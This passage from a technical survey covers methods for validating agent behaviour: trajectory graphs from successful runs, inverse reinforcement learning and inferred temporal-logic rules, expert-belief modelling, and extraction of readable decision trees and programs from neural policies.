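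A second check can cover this gap. *Task Success Is Not Enough* defines what the agent is authorised to change in each task and uses a program to detect any other changes. *LlamaTouch* lets people mark items that must not appear on the screen. Both methods require someone to write part of the specification, which learning from examples was meant to avoid. GitHub's developers plan to learn forbidden paths from failed runs, but this would cover only the kinds of harm that have already occurred.

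### What if the language model misjudges a screen?

A wrong decision about whether two screens match can affect the test in three ways:

| Mistake | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Treats "Saved" and "Could not save" as the same state | A failed run can pass |
| Treats the Search screens in two sample runs as different states | Search stops being essential, so a run that skips it can pass |
| Fails to recognise the Search screen in a new run | A correct run fails |

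The second mistake is failing to merge states that match. GitHub's developers merge states only when the language model is certain that they match, and this caution can make the test more lenient. If the model keeps the Search screens apart, the graph has two parallel branches and neither screen is on every path to Save.

*DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models could find a single difference between two screenshots of a web page. The best model found 40.7% of the differences. For text changes, the best result was 70.3%, from Claude Opus 4.7, which reported a difference in only 0.4% of identical pairs. Most of the changes were minor styling changes that a tester would want to ignore, and newer models may do better. But missing 30% of text changes would be serious if the text showed whether a file had been saved.

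In *DiffSpot*, changes to text altered few pixels, although the models found them more often than most other changes. A visual comparison could therefore merge two screens that differ only in a short error message before the language model compares them.

This brings back Wallace's recursive validation problem on a smaller scale. A person can easily read the list Open, Login, Search, Save, but what counts as "Search" depends on a model that nobody can read. A validator can inspect the merged screenshots from the sample runs and the language model's explanation and confidence level for each comparison. But every new run needs new comparisons, and reviewing them all would remove much of the benefit of automation. It would be more practical to have people label a sample of screenshot pairs and measure how often the model is wrong, but Sharma and colleagues report no such measurement.

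### Graphs of other agents' behaviour

*AgentLens* adapts the method to coding agents. It merges five successful runs on the same task into one graph, then scores other runs on how far they overlap with the graph and how orderly they are. A successful run scored higher than a failed one about 77% of the time. Comparing each run with the successful runs one by one did slightly better, at about 81%, but the graph also shows where a run departed from the successful runs, which a single similarity score does not.

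The choice of sample runs mattered here too. In a test on one task, it accounted for 64.1% of the variation in the method's accuracy. Sahoo and colleagues also found that 15 of the 122 Lucky Passes were valid solutions that scored poorly because they took an unusual route.

*Automata from Agent Traces* also starts with a prefix tree, but merges all states that follow the same type of action. Across 12 datasets, this produced state machines with only 7 to 43 states. On the eight datasets of real runs with recorded outcomes, the machines rejected at least 99.9% of sequences whose steps had been shuffled. They were weakest at detecting missing steps, rejecting 61% to 98% of sequences with a step missing, depending on the dataset. The dominator test is strongest on this kind of error, provided the missing step is essential.

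How well a run fit the state machine predicted its success no better than chance, partly because the machines were built from both successful and failed runs. Predictions were much better when they also used details such as how often the agent visited each state and how unusual its steps were. On the dataset where it did best, the resulting classifier ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time.

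A graph can also show developers where to intervene. *GUITAR* (2026) merges screens that serve the same function and finds that agents' failures cluster in a few of the resulting states. Guidance for those states raised the agents' success rate by 2.8 percentage points. On held-out runs, the average gain across seven agents was 1.88 points.

All these graphs cover only situations that occurred in the recordings. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, Lin and Briand (2026) instead build a graph by talking to the agent. Their program then replays a conversation up to a chosen point, such as an identity check, and tries something unexpected there. On four customer-service agents, it tested an average of 38.8 to 46.0 distinct checks and confirmation steps per agent, and 2 to 7 fewer without the graph to guide the tests. This method finds situations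 that no sample run contains, but the graph cannot show what the agent should do in them. A separate language model decides whether each response is acceptable, using only the conversation.

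## Can inferred goals and rules describe what an expert is doing?

A test built from successful runs is of little use in a situation none of them covered, where knowing the expert's goal would help more. For example, a validator who knows that a pilot calls the tower to avoid other traffic can work out that, if the radio fails, the pilot should avoid traffic some other way. Wallace's method relies on experts to state their goals, but other methods try to infer goals or rules from what the expert did.

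### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives each situation a number for how desirable it is, and trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations and looks for a reward function that would make the demonstrated actions good choices. Ng and Russell set out methods for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

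A standard version comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It assumes that experts choose better runs more often, but not always:

P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ))

Here τ is a whole run and R(τ) is its total reward. Runs with equal rewards are equally likely. If one route has a reward of −10 and the only other route has −11, the expert takes the better one *e* ≈ 2.7 times as often, or on about 73% of trips. Many other distributions would match the expert's averages, such as the average miles of motorway per trip, but the maximum-entropy distribution adds no preferences beyond those averages.

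The reward is a weighted sum of features that a person chose. Training raises a feature's weight when the expert's runs contain more of that feature than the model predicts, and lowers the weight when they contain less. The formula is exact only if each action has a predictable result. For other environments, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on the expert's behaviour. The method also requires information about where each action leads, such as a road map.

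"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" infers route preferences from GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Its model describes routes by the type of road, its speed and number of lanes, and the turns between roads. On trips held back from training, the predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the drivers' real ones, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The inferred preferences are fairly readable, because each kind of road and turn has a cost that converts into seconds. But the model doesn't separate the reasons for a high cost, which for a turn could include danger, stress or fuel as well as time.

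### Two goals that explain the same flights

Suppose a pilot's home airfield has two approaches. The northern one takes 12 minutes and crosses a lake, and the southern one takes 8 minutes and crosses a town. The pilot nearly always takes the northern one. Perhaps the pilot avoids towns, so a route loses 1 point per minute and 10 points for crossing a town. Or perhaps the pilot likes to be near water in case of an emergency, so a route loses 1 point per minute but gains 10 points for crossing a lake.

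| Approach | Reward if the pilot avoids towns | Reward if the pilot prefers lakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home, north: 12 minutes, lake | −12 | −2 |
| Home, south: 8 minutes, town | −18 | −8 |
| New airfield, west: 12 minutes, lake | −12 | −2 |
| New airfield, east: 8 minutes, fields | −8 | −8 |

At home, flying north scores 6 higher than flying south under both rewards. The maximum-entropy formula therefore predicts under both that the pilot flies north on about 99.8% of flights, and no number of recordings from home can show which reward is right. At the new airfield, a pilot who avoids towns would fly east over the fields, and one who prefers lakes would fly west.

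*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes two further ambiguities. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any expert. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The maximum-entropy formula removes much of this ambiguity, because a constant reward would predict equal use of the two approaches and a larger multiple would predict a more consistent pilot, but it cannot separate the town from the lake. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out, for several kinds of data, which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data.

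How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that it is harmless if every plausible reward leads to the same outcome. An agent that will only fly from the home airfield can use either reward. But a validator who takes "avoids towns" to be the pilot's goal, and approves the agent for other airfields on that basis, may be wrong about both the pilot and the agent.

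### Inferring rules instead of rewards

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a learned reward that fails after a small change to the environment. A simulated robot had to reach a recharging tile without touching lava. The researchers used the maximum-entropy method to learn a reward from demonstrations, and a robot following that reward avoided the lava. When they removed one recharging tile, the best path under the same reward went through the lava, even though there was a safe path to another recharging tile. Other gains can outweigh a reward's penalty for touching lava, whereas a rule can forbid touching it.

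Engineers can write such rules by hand or learn them from examples, and *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) treats these as the two main routes. The usual language is temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. For example:

¬enter **U** cleared

The symbol ¬ means "not" and **U** means "until", so the formula roughly means "never enter the zone until cleared". The standard definition of "until" also requires that clearance eventually come, so an agent that waited outside for the whole run without being cleared would violate the formula. Experiments with readers can test whether people notice such details.

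Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues choose among candidate rules by how surprising it is that the demonstrations obey them. If five demonstrations all obey a rule that random actions would satisfy with probability *q*, the rule's score is proportional to (1/*q*)⁵. A rule that random actions satisfy 99% of the time scores about 1.05, and one they satisfy half the time scores 32. The method also allows for a few demonstrations that break the rule.

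In their experiment, the robot already had rules requiring it to recharge and avoid lava. Five demonstrations followed an additional, unstated rule that after stepping in water, the robot must visit a drying tile before recharging. The program searched 930 candidates in about 95 seconds and found exactly this rule. It could be added to the existing rules with just a logical "and", whereas combining two rewards requires choosing weights to balance them. But the test was small, and the researchers had designed the set of candidates to include the right answer.

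Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, observe that apprentices can tell whether someone has done a task correctly long before they can do it themselves. Their rules combine three templates: something must always hold, a step must eventually happen, and one step must not happen until another has. The templates for steps can be conditional, so a rule could require a call to the tower before landing, but only if the radio works. The program estimates how probable each combination is, given the demonstrations. It favours stricter combinations because a demonstration is unlikely to satisfy many requirements by accident.

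This preference can turn a habit into a rule. In an experiment that Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021) describe more fully in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, six people set a dinner table a total of 71 times. The true rules were to keep their wrists away from the centrepiece, to put out every piece the meal needed, and to place the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. With one set of starting assumptions, the program's top five answers always included the correct rules. With another, its top answer after all 71 demonstrations also required placing the fork before the spoon, which people had done in 67 of them without being asked to.

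The researchers consider such extra orderings harmless, because a robot that obeys them still sets the table correctly. But in a validator they would cause false alarms, since a robot that put the spoon down first would fail the check.

Shah and colleagues also applied the method to 24 simulated air-combat exercises, which an expert had judged from a mission commander's perspective. For each of three objectives, the program learned rules that separated success from failure. On exercises held back from training, the rules had weighted F1 scores between 0.67 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement with the expert. Neural networks scored about 0.5, but they had learned only to predict the more common outcome, so they were a weak comparison.

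The rules for the third objective, losing no more than 25% of friendly aircraft, also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and the friendly side to shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters. Neither is necessary for keeping losses low, but both tended to happen in the exercises where losses were low. This is much like a policy that brakes because the dashboard lamp is on, except that anyone who reads the rules can see the mistake and delete the unnecessary conditions.

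### Asking the expert about the difference

When recordings fit several rules, a program can ask the expert to choose between them. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), the expert doesn't have to read any logic to do this. The program keeps every candidate rule that fits the answers so far, finds a run that one rule allows and another forbids, and asks the expert whether that run is acceptable.

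In one example, a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a delivery and not pick up anything else in between. At one stage, the program's best guess at the rule requires only that a delivery comes later. The program then shows the user a run in which the robot makes two pickups and then a delivery. The user rejects the run, which rules out the guess. The program found the full rule after 16 such labels when the user also gave a hint in plain English that each pickup needs a delivery, and after 20 without the hint.

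The program identified all 36 target rules when it compared all the remaining candidates. On average it needed fewer than seven labels beyond the first ten, even though there were sometimes millions of candidates. A simulated teacher always labelled the runs correctly. A person would sometimes make mistakes, and one wrong label could eliminate the right rule, because the program permanently discards any rule that conflicts with a label.

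Recordings can contain errors too. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) considers small variations of each recording, as if a sensor had misread a few values, and requires only that at least one version fits the rule. The learned rules were closer to the true ones than those from earlier methods.

All these methods build rules from a predefined list of facts. If the list doesn't include "the radio works", no amount of data will produce an exception for a failed radio. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2021) searches a much larger space of rules but still uses only a small number of predefined facts.

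### Why a goal does not tell a reader the next action

A reward or rule can be short because it leaves out how to achieve the goal. "Land as soon as possible after clearance" fits on one line, but an agent that follows it also needs a planner, a program that works out which actions lead to the goal. The planner needs a model of the aircraft or many practice flights. A person who reads only the goal has to work out the actions themselves. When the tile disappeared, the best path changed even though the numbers for lava and recharging stayed the same, and someone reading those numbers would probably not have foreseen the change.

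A rule leaves the expert's behaviour even more open than a reward does, because many behaviours may satisfy it. For example, a robot that never moves satisfies the rule "never recharge while wet". But a program can check whether a finished run followed the rule without any planning. A reward can be used to score the run, but it doesn't specify what score counts as passing.

Learning also takes a lot of computation, because the program has to use a planner to work out what an expert with each candidate goal would do. For rules, *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) reduced the time this takes from exponential to polynomial in the length of a run.

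Recent work makes the reward itself easier to read. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the reward as a Python function:

1. The model reads expert runs and random runs, and writes several functions meant to score the expert's states higher.
2. It revises the functions using examples that they score wrongly, and the program keeps the best ones.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the best function. The policy's runs become new examples of non-expert behaviour, and the process repeats.

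On four simulated walking and hopping robots, policies trained on Python reward functions written by the language model Qwen3-Coder-30B earned 83% to 98% as much true reward as policies trained on the true reward. The method needed about 2,000 calls to the language model for each task. A validator can read the reward function but has to run the trained policy to find out how the robot walks.

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) infer a reward for language models from human-written answers, using a small set of features of each response. The reward improved models whether or not they had first been fine-tuned on demonstrations. A reader can see which features the reward favours but can't tell from it which words the model will write.

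### Modelling what the expert believes

*Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Jarrett and colleagues, 2023) argues that rewards are too remote from individual actions to explain them. Its method, INTERPOLE, instead models what an expert believes at each step and the point at which a change in belief leads to a different action.

They applied it to doctors deciding whether to order an MRI scan for patients who might have Alzheimer's disease. The doctor's belief is a set of three probabilities, for normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. After each visit, the model updates the belief:

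new belief in *s*′ ∝ Σₛ (old belief in *s*) × T(*s*′|*s*, *a*) × O(*z*|*a*, *s*′)

T is the probability, in the doctor's view, that a patient moves from condition *s* to *s*′ after action *a*, and O is the probability, in the doctor's view, of test result *z* for a patient in condition *s*′. Both describe the doctor's beliefs about the disease, and these beliefs may be mistaken.

Each action has a point in the space of beliefs, and the doctor most often takes the action whose point is nearest to their current belief. With two conditions, if the point for ordering a scan were at a 60% chance of impairment and the point for not ordering one were at 20%, the more likely choice would change at 40%. The program learns these points together with T and O from the recorded visits. The fitted model gives the probability of each action directly, so it doesn't need a planner, as a reward would.

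The data covered 1,737 patients who had check-ups every six months. One patient had no scan at the first two visits, although the fitted model strongly favoured scanning. A scan at the third visit showed that impairment was almost certain, and the doctor might have learned this a year earlier. About 6.5% of patients showed this pattern. The model also suggested that 19% of scans may have been unnecessary, because no possible result would have changed the doctor's belief much.

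These figures depend on how well the model represents the doctors, which is hard to check. INTERPOLE predicted their decisions about as well as behavioural cloning with a neural network, but neither predicted them well. Given one visit with a scan and one without, INTERPOLE would pick out the one with the scan about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of nine clinicians from four countries who looked at the results, all preferred the charts of changing beliefs to the raw medical history, and seven preferred the decision boundaries to a learned reward. This shows that clinicians like the format, but not that the doctors held the inferred beliefs.

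A simulation could check whether inferred goals and rules describe what an expert is doing, because the researchers knew what the simulated doctor believed. This doctor trusted a diagnostic test too much, and would declare a patient healthy at about 90% confidence. INTERPOLE recovered this threshold, while a rival method that assumed the doctor understood the test correctly put it at about 70%.

Both explanations predicted much the same behaviour, which was to declare the patient healthy after two negative results. Suppose the doctor starts undecided and thinks each negative result triples the odds of health. Two results then raise the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If each result really multiplies the odds by only 1.5, two results raise them to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. A hospital that accepted the first explanation would retrain the doctor on the test's accuracy, while one that accepted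 the second might conclude that the doctor is reckless.

The simulated doctor reasoned the way INTERPOLE assumes, but real doctors may not. Hüyük and colleagues claim only that the method describes how people effectively behave, not that it finds their real intentions.

### How bad could a policy be if the goal is uncertain?

A validator may not need to know which goal is right if a policy does well under all the likely ones. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how much worse a policy might be than the best possible policy for the expert's unknown reward:

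1. Draw many reward functions, choosing more often those that explain the demonstrations well.
2. For each one, find the best policy and calculate how much more reward it would earn than the policy under test. This difference is the policy loss.
3. Sort the losses and report a high one, such as the 95th percentile.

The program fixes the overall size of the reward weights, because scaling them up would otherwise make the loss arbitrarily large. It also raises the bound to allow for having sampled only a limited number of rewards. With 1,000 samples, the 95th percentile would be the 950th smallest loss, but the program reports the 961st to be 95% confident that the bound isn't too low.

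The researchers first tried this on 200 random grid worlds, where they knew the true reward. The bound was at least as high as the true loss in 98% of cases, averaged across tests with different numbers of demonstrations. An older method with a stricter guarantee would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to give a bound as tight as the new method gave after one demonstration.

The second test used a driving simulator and one demonstration, in which a car changed lanes at random but never hit anything or left the road. The program had to rank three policies:

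| Policy | Average collisions | Brown and Niekum's bound | Bound from comparing habits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The last column comes from a simpler method that compares how often each policy and the demonstrator were in each lane or in a collision. It ranked the only safe policy last because that policy stayed in the right lane and the demonstrator did not. Brown and Niekum's method ranked the three policies correctly because the demonstrator's individual choices were evidence that collisions mattered and lanes did not.

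The bound depends on a setting for how much to trust the expert. When a fifth of the expert's actions were random but the setting was for near-perfect skill, the bound was often lower than the true loss. Moderate settings worked, but Brown and Niekum had no way of choosing one for a new expert. The calculation is also slow because the program has to find the best policy for every reward it draws.

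Even a correct bound covers only rewards built from the chosen features. In the driving test, the features were the car's lane and whether it was in a collision. A policy that drove within inches of the car in front could have a low bound, even if the expert cared a lot about keeping a safe distance.

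## Can a neural policy be translated into one that people can read?

Rewards and rules are short because they leave out how to act. Policy extraction instead starts with a neural network that already performs the task and translates it into something shorter. A learning program uses the network as the expert and fits a small decision tree, computer program or linear formula to the network's actions.

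A network is a convenient expert to copy because it can label millions of states, including ones that no pilot would willingly enter, and it often comes with an estimate of each action's value. But most of the networks in this research learned by trial and error from a reward, not from human recordings. A readable copy shows at best how the network behaves, and a validator still has to decide whether a human expert would behave that way.

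### How VIPER builds a tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which adapts DAgger, a method in which the expert labels the states that the learner reaches. DAgger treats all mistakes alike. A small decision tree is bound to make some mistakes, so VIPER tries to avoid them in the states where they would do the most harm.

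To do this, it uses the network's estimates of future reward. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and the network makes every later choice. V(s) is the total if the network chooses this action too. The weight of a state is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

which is the most that one wrong action could cost there. At cruising height, a wrong movement of the stick might cost 1 point out of 100, because the network can correct it a moment later. At low speed just above the ground, it might cost all 100.

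VIPER then works as follows:

1. Run the network and record each state with the action the network took.
2. Draw a training set from all the recorded pairs, choosing each pair with a probability proportional to w(s).
3. Fit a decision tree to this set.
4. Run the tree, and record the states it reaches with the actions the network would have taken there.
5. Add these pairs to the earlier ones and repeat from step 2. At the end, keep the tree that performs best in validation.

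With the weights above, a recorded state near the ground is 100 times as likely to enter the training set as one at cruising height. If the network gives only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms in place of Q. Bastani and colleagues prove a performance guarantee for a general version of the method, but the proof does not cover decision trees.

The trees performed well, but their size depended heavily on the task:

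| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The scores in the first three rows are the highest possible. Weighting made the trees much smaller. Plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score in Atari Pong, about ten times as many as VIPER. VIPER needed only 127 nodes to score 20, so gaining the last point made the tree six times as large.

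The Atari tree also received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as numbers, whereas the network worked from the screen. On a real machine, another program would have to extract those numbers from camera images, and reading the tree would not reveal that program's mistakes.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that software could formally verify, so human readability was not their aim. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can always look up the tests behind a VIPER tree's action but cannot simulate a deep tree themselves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that VIPER does not find the best possible balance between size and performance.

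VIPER also has to keep querying the network. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) avoids this by learning a linear policy from a fixed set of recordings. The method rewards the copy for matching the network's action probabilities and for choosing actions to which the network assigns high value. In the paper's example of a trading program, whether the program buys hardly matters on most days, so a simple copy that can't be accurate everywhere should be accurate in the few moments when prices move sharply.

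### Cutting a tree down

If an extracted tree is too large, a developer can prune it, as Sammut and colleagues did with their autopilots. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) began with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Their most successful method counts how often the agent visits each node, removes a batch of the least visited nodes and runs the tree again. If the score falls too far, the method splits the batch in half and tries removing each half separately.

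On a simulated lunar landing, the full tree scored 236.5, about 90% of the network's score. The score fell to roughly 140 to 160 at around 120 leaves, then rose to 206 at 32 leaves, just above the 200 that counts as solving the task. Scores varied so much between runs that some of this recovery may be due to chance.

The method needs the repeated test runs because visit counts alone are a poor guide to which nodes matter. Some nodes that the agent rarely visits are crucial for a high score. For example, a branch for recovering from a stall might be used once in a hundred flights.

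### When 99% agreement is not enough

Rare states cause the same trouble for fidelity, which researchers usually measure as the percentage of states in which the copy and the network choose the same action. Suppose a network makes 100,000 decisions in test flights, 1,000 of them close to a stall. A tree matches the network on all the routine decisions and on none of the others. Its fidelity is

99,000 / 100,000 = 99%

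A tree with 99% fidelity to the network can still disagree with it near a stall, where a pilot should lower the nose to regain speed. If the network lowers the nose and the tree raises it, a validator who reads the tree will report a deadly fault that the network does not have. If the network raises the nose and the tree lowers it, the validator will read a sensible rule for recovering from stalls and approve a dangerous agent.

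Weighting the states as VIPER does would expose the first case. If a routine decision has a weight of 1 and a decision near a stall has a weight of 100, the weighted fidelity is

99,000 / (99,000 + 100,000) ≈ 50%

VIPER's weights are large where a bad action would greatly reduce the network's expected return, so they can overlook states in which the network will fail whatever action comes next. If the network crashes after every stall regardless of the next action, then V(s) and all the values of Q(s, a) are about equally low, and w(s) is close to zero. A validator would do better to choose the dangerous states independently of these weights and measure fidelity in those states.

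Bastani and colleagues construct an extreme example in a corridor with, say, 99 squares on each side of the start. The network walks 98 squares to the left and drops through a hatch to collect a reward of 300. A policy that always goes left agrees with the network on 99 of 100 moves but walks past the hatch and earns nothing, whereas a policy that always goes right agrees on one move in 100 and earns almost 300 at the right end.

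Real tasks show a milder version of this. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) translated several game-playing networks into decision trees and into logistic regression models, which calculate a weighted sum for each action and favour the action with the highest. For one network on the lunar landing task, the tree matched the network in 78% of states and the logistic model in 73%. But the tree achieved only 45.6% of the network's score, while the logistic model achieved 198.4%.

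### Replacing the network or only reading the copy

Whether that logistic model is a success depends on its use. If it replaces the network, their disagreements no longer matter. It lands the craft better, and people can read the formulas that control it. If the network stays in control, the logistic model is only a surrogate, and a surrogate that scores twice as high as the network cannot describe well how the network flies.

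Repairing the tree likewise changes the play only if the tree, not the network, is the player. On the simplified Pong game, a verification program found that VIPER's tree could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth. The network did not have this fault. Bastani and colleagues added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in that situation, which made the tree safe to use as the player.

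A surrogate's published fidelity may not apply to the version that people see. Qian and colleagues cut their printed trees to a depth of three to fit the page, but measure fidelity and score on the full trees. The printed tree therefore approximates the full tree, which itself approximates the neural policy.

In the trees for the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, an image-processing network first reduces the screen to 16 numbers, and the tree contains tests such as F₁₃ ≤ 0.81. A reader can follow this test but can't tell whether it is sensible, because F₁₃ has no known meaning. The tests in the lunar landing trees, by contrast, refer to vertical speed and rotation.

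A model that people only read does not have to cover every state. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, learned logical rules for chess from beginners' moves. They measured coverage, the share of positions to which a rule applies, separately from how far the rule's suggested moves were from the players' own. Separate measures would suit a surrogate too. A validator could rely on a few accurate rules for landing while knowing that they do not describe stalls.

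### Extracting a program

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) translated trained networks into short programs. A person first writes a sketch that sets out what kind of program to look for. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed if-statements that switch between PID controllers, which are standard controllers that respond to the current error, its recent total and its rate of change. A search algorithm then fills in the conditions and numbers so that the program imitates the network. As in DAgger, the search also uses the network's actions in states that the new program reaches.

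One resulting program controlled the accelerator using only two of the 29 sensors. It aimed for an engine speed of 0.44 when the car was almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise.

| | Network | Program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lap time on the easier training track | 54.27 seconds | 61.56 seconds |
| Lap time on the harder training track | 1 minute 49.66 seconds | 2 minutes 38.87 seconds |
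| New tracks completed, out of four | 0 | 4 |

The programs were slower than the networks, especially on the harder track, but they steered more smoothly and finished on all four new tracks, while the networks crashed on all of them. The programs are therefore attractive replacements for the networks, but they would have been misleading surrogates, because a validator could not have predicted the networks' crashes by inspecting the programs.

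Some of the credit belongs to the person who wrote the sketch. Without a sketch, the search reached its 12-hour limit without producing a program that could complete a race. People also choose the limits on program length. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which applies programmatic policies to scheduling, limits program depth to four because, although greater depth gives stronger policies, large programs are hard to understand.

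### Training the readable policy directly

In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) train a readable tree by reinforcement learning instead of translating a neural policy. This is difficult because this kind of training improves a policy through many tiny adjustments, and a yes-or-no test does not respond smoothly to them. Moving a threshold from 100 to 100.1 knots usually changes nothing but occasionally reverses an action.

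Earlier researchers trained trees with soft tests, which blend the two branches, and made the tests strict afterwards. This could ruin the policy. On a lane-keeping task, the average score fell from 465 to −43,526. Paleja and colleagues use strict tests from the start in their interpretable continuous control trees, but calculate each adjustment as if the tests were soft, so people read the same tree that earned the reward in training.

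Each test in a tree uses one reading, and each leaf contains a short formula. One lunar landing tree sets the main engine's thrust to 2.1 times the tilt plus 0.2 when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the rotation rate is above zero.

The table compares these trees, with two readings in each leaf formula, with trees that imitated a network through DAgger:

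| Average score | Tree that imitated the network | Tree trained directly | Largest network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lunar landing | 184.7 | 258.4 | 298.5 |
| Lane keeping | 395.2 | 458.5 | 478.2 |
| Traffic on a multi-lane ring | 1,249.4 | 1,280.4 | 1,011.9 |
| Traffic on a figure-eight road | 1,113.8 | 1,088.6 | 1,104.3 |

The comparison overstates the benefit of direct training, because the directly trained trees had formulas in their leaves while the imitating trees had only fixed actions. When both kinds had fixed actions, direct training did better on three of the study's six tasks and worse on the other three, so the formulas seem to explain much of the advantage. The tree's large lead over the network on the multi-lane ring is also partly due to the choice of network, since a smaller one scored 1,239.5.

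A small tree can still be a bad driving policy. In ten test drives on a simulated stretch of the I-94 motorway in Michigan, a four-leaf tree with two readings per formula made no unsafe lane changes, while a four-leaf tree with one reading per formula made 30. Neither had a collision.

### Measuring readability without readers

Counting nodes or leaves works for comparing two trees, but not for comparing a tree with a formula. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, looked for measures that apply to any policy without a study with people. They divide simulatability into the effort of working out one action and the effort of reading the whole policy. They approximate the first by timing how long a computer takes to choose an action, and the second by measuring the size of the policy's code in bytes.

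Both numbers depend on how the code is written. A software library can hide hundreds of multiplications behind one fast command. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" every policy into plain Python, with each calculation written out, and run them all on the same type of processor. Before unfolding, policies of the same type got almost the same readability values even when one was much larger than another.

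One of their unfolded policies is for a car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With the car's position as *x* and its velocity as *v*, it calculates a score for each action and takes the highest:

| Action | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Push left | 0.969*x* − 30.830*v* + 0.575 |
| Do not push | −0.205*x* + 22.592*v* − 0.63 |
| Push right | −0.763*x* + 8.237*v* + 0.054 |

At *x* = −0.5 and *v* = 0.02, the scores are about −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the car pushes right. If *v* is −0.02 instead, they are about 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, and it pushes left. In both cases the car pushes in the direction it is already moving, but a reader needs twelve multiplications to see this simple idea.

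The study compared 15 types of policy. One was linear, like the example, and four were small neural networks. The other ten were trees in five sizes, half of them ordinary and half "oblique", meaning that a single test can combine several readings. The study trained policies of each type to imitate existing networks on 16 tasks: eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games in which the policy receives the positions of objects. The result was about 40,000 policies, some 35,000 of them for the control problems and only 400 for Atari.

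The most readable type of policy depended on the measure used. Trees needed less time than neural networks to choose an action, because each decision follows only one path through the tree. But when readability was measured by code size, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

Greater readability did not always lower performance. On the lunar landing task, policies could be made more readable, up to a point, without losing reward. In Pong, only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise by stopping it from fitting accidental details of the training data.

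No type of policy was best on every task. A small neural network best balanced readability and reward on the lunar landing task, and a tree did in Pong. Neural networks generally performed best on the control problems, and trees on the Atari games.

The simple policies almost always matched their teachers on the control problems, but on average they fell short on the robots and Atari games. None solved the Atari game Seaquest, where each state consists of 180 numbers. Ringer and Tokic found similar losses on complex robots. Their tree for half-cheetah scored 5,023 against the network's 8,898, and their tree for a walking robot scored 1,815 against 3,917.

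The two measures agree with earlier studies of human readers on some broad points, such as trees being easier to follow than equations, but Kohler and colleagues did not test the measures on people reading these policies. A computer can multiply by 30.830 about as quickly as it can compare two numbers, but most people cannot. The measures also don't account for meaning, so renaming "vertical speed" as "F13" would make the code smaller and therefore more readable by this standard.

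### Do a policy's written reasons guide its actions?

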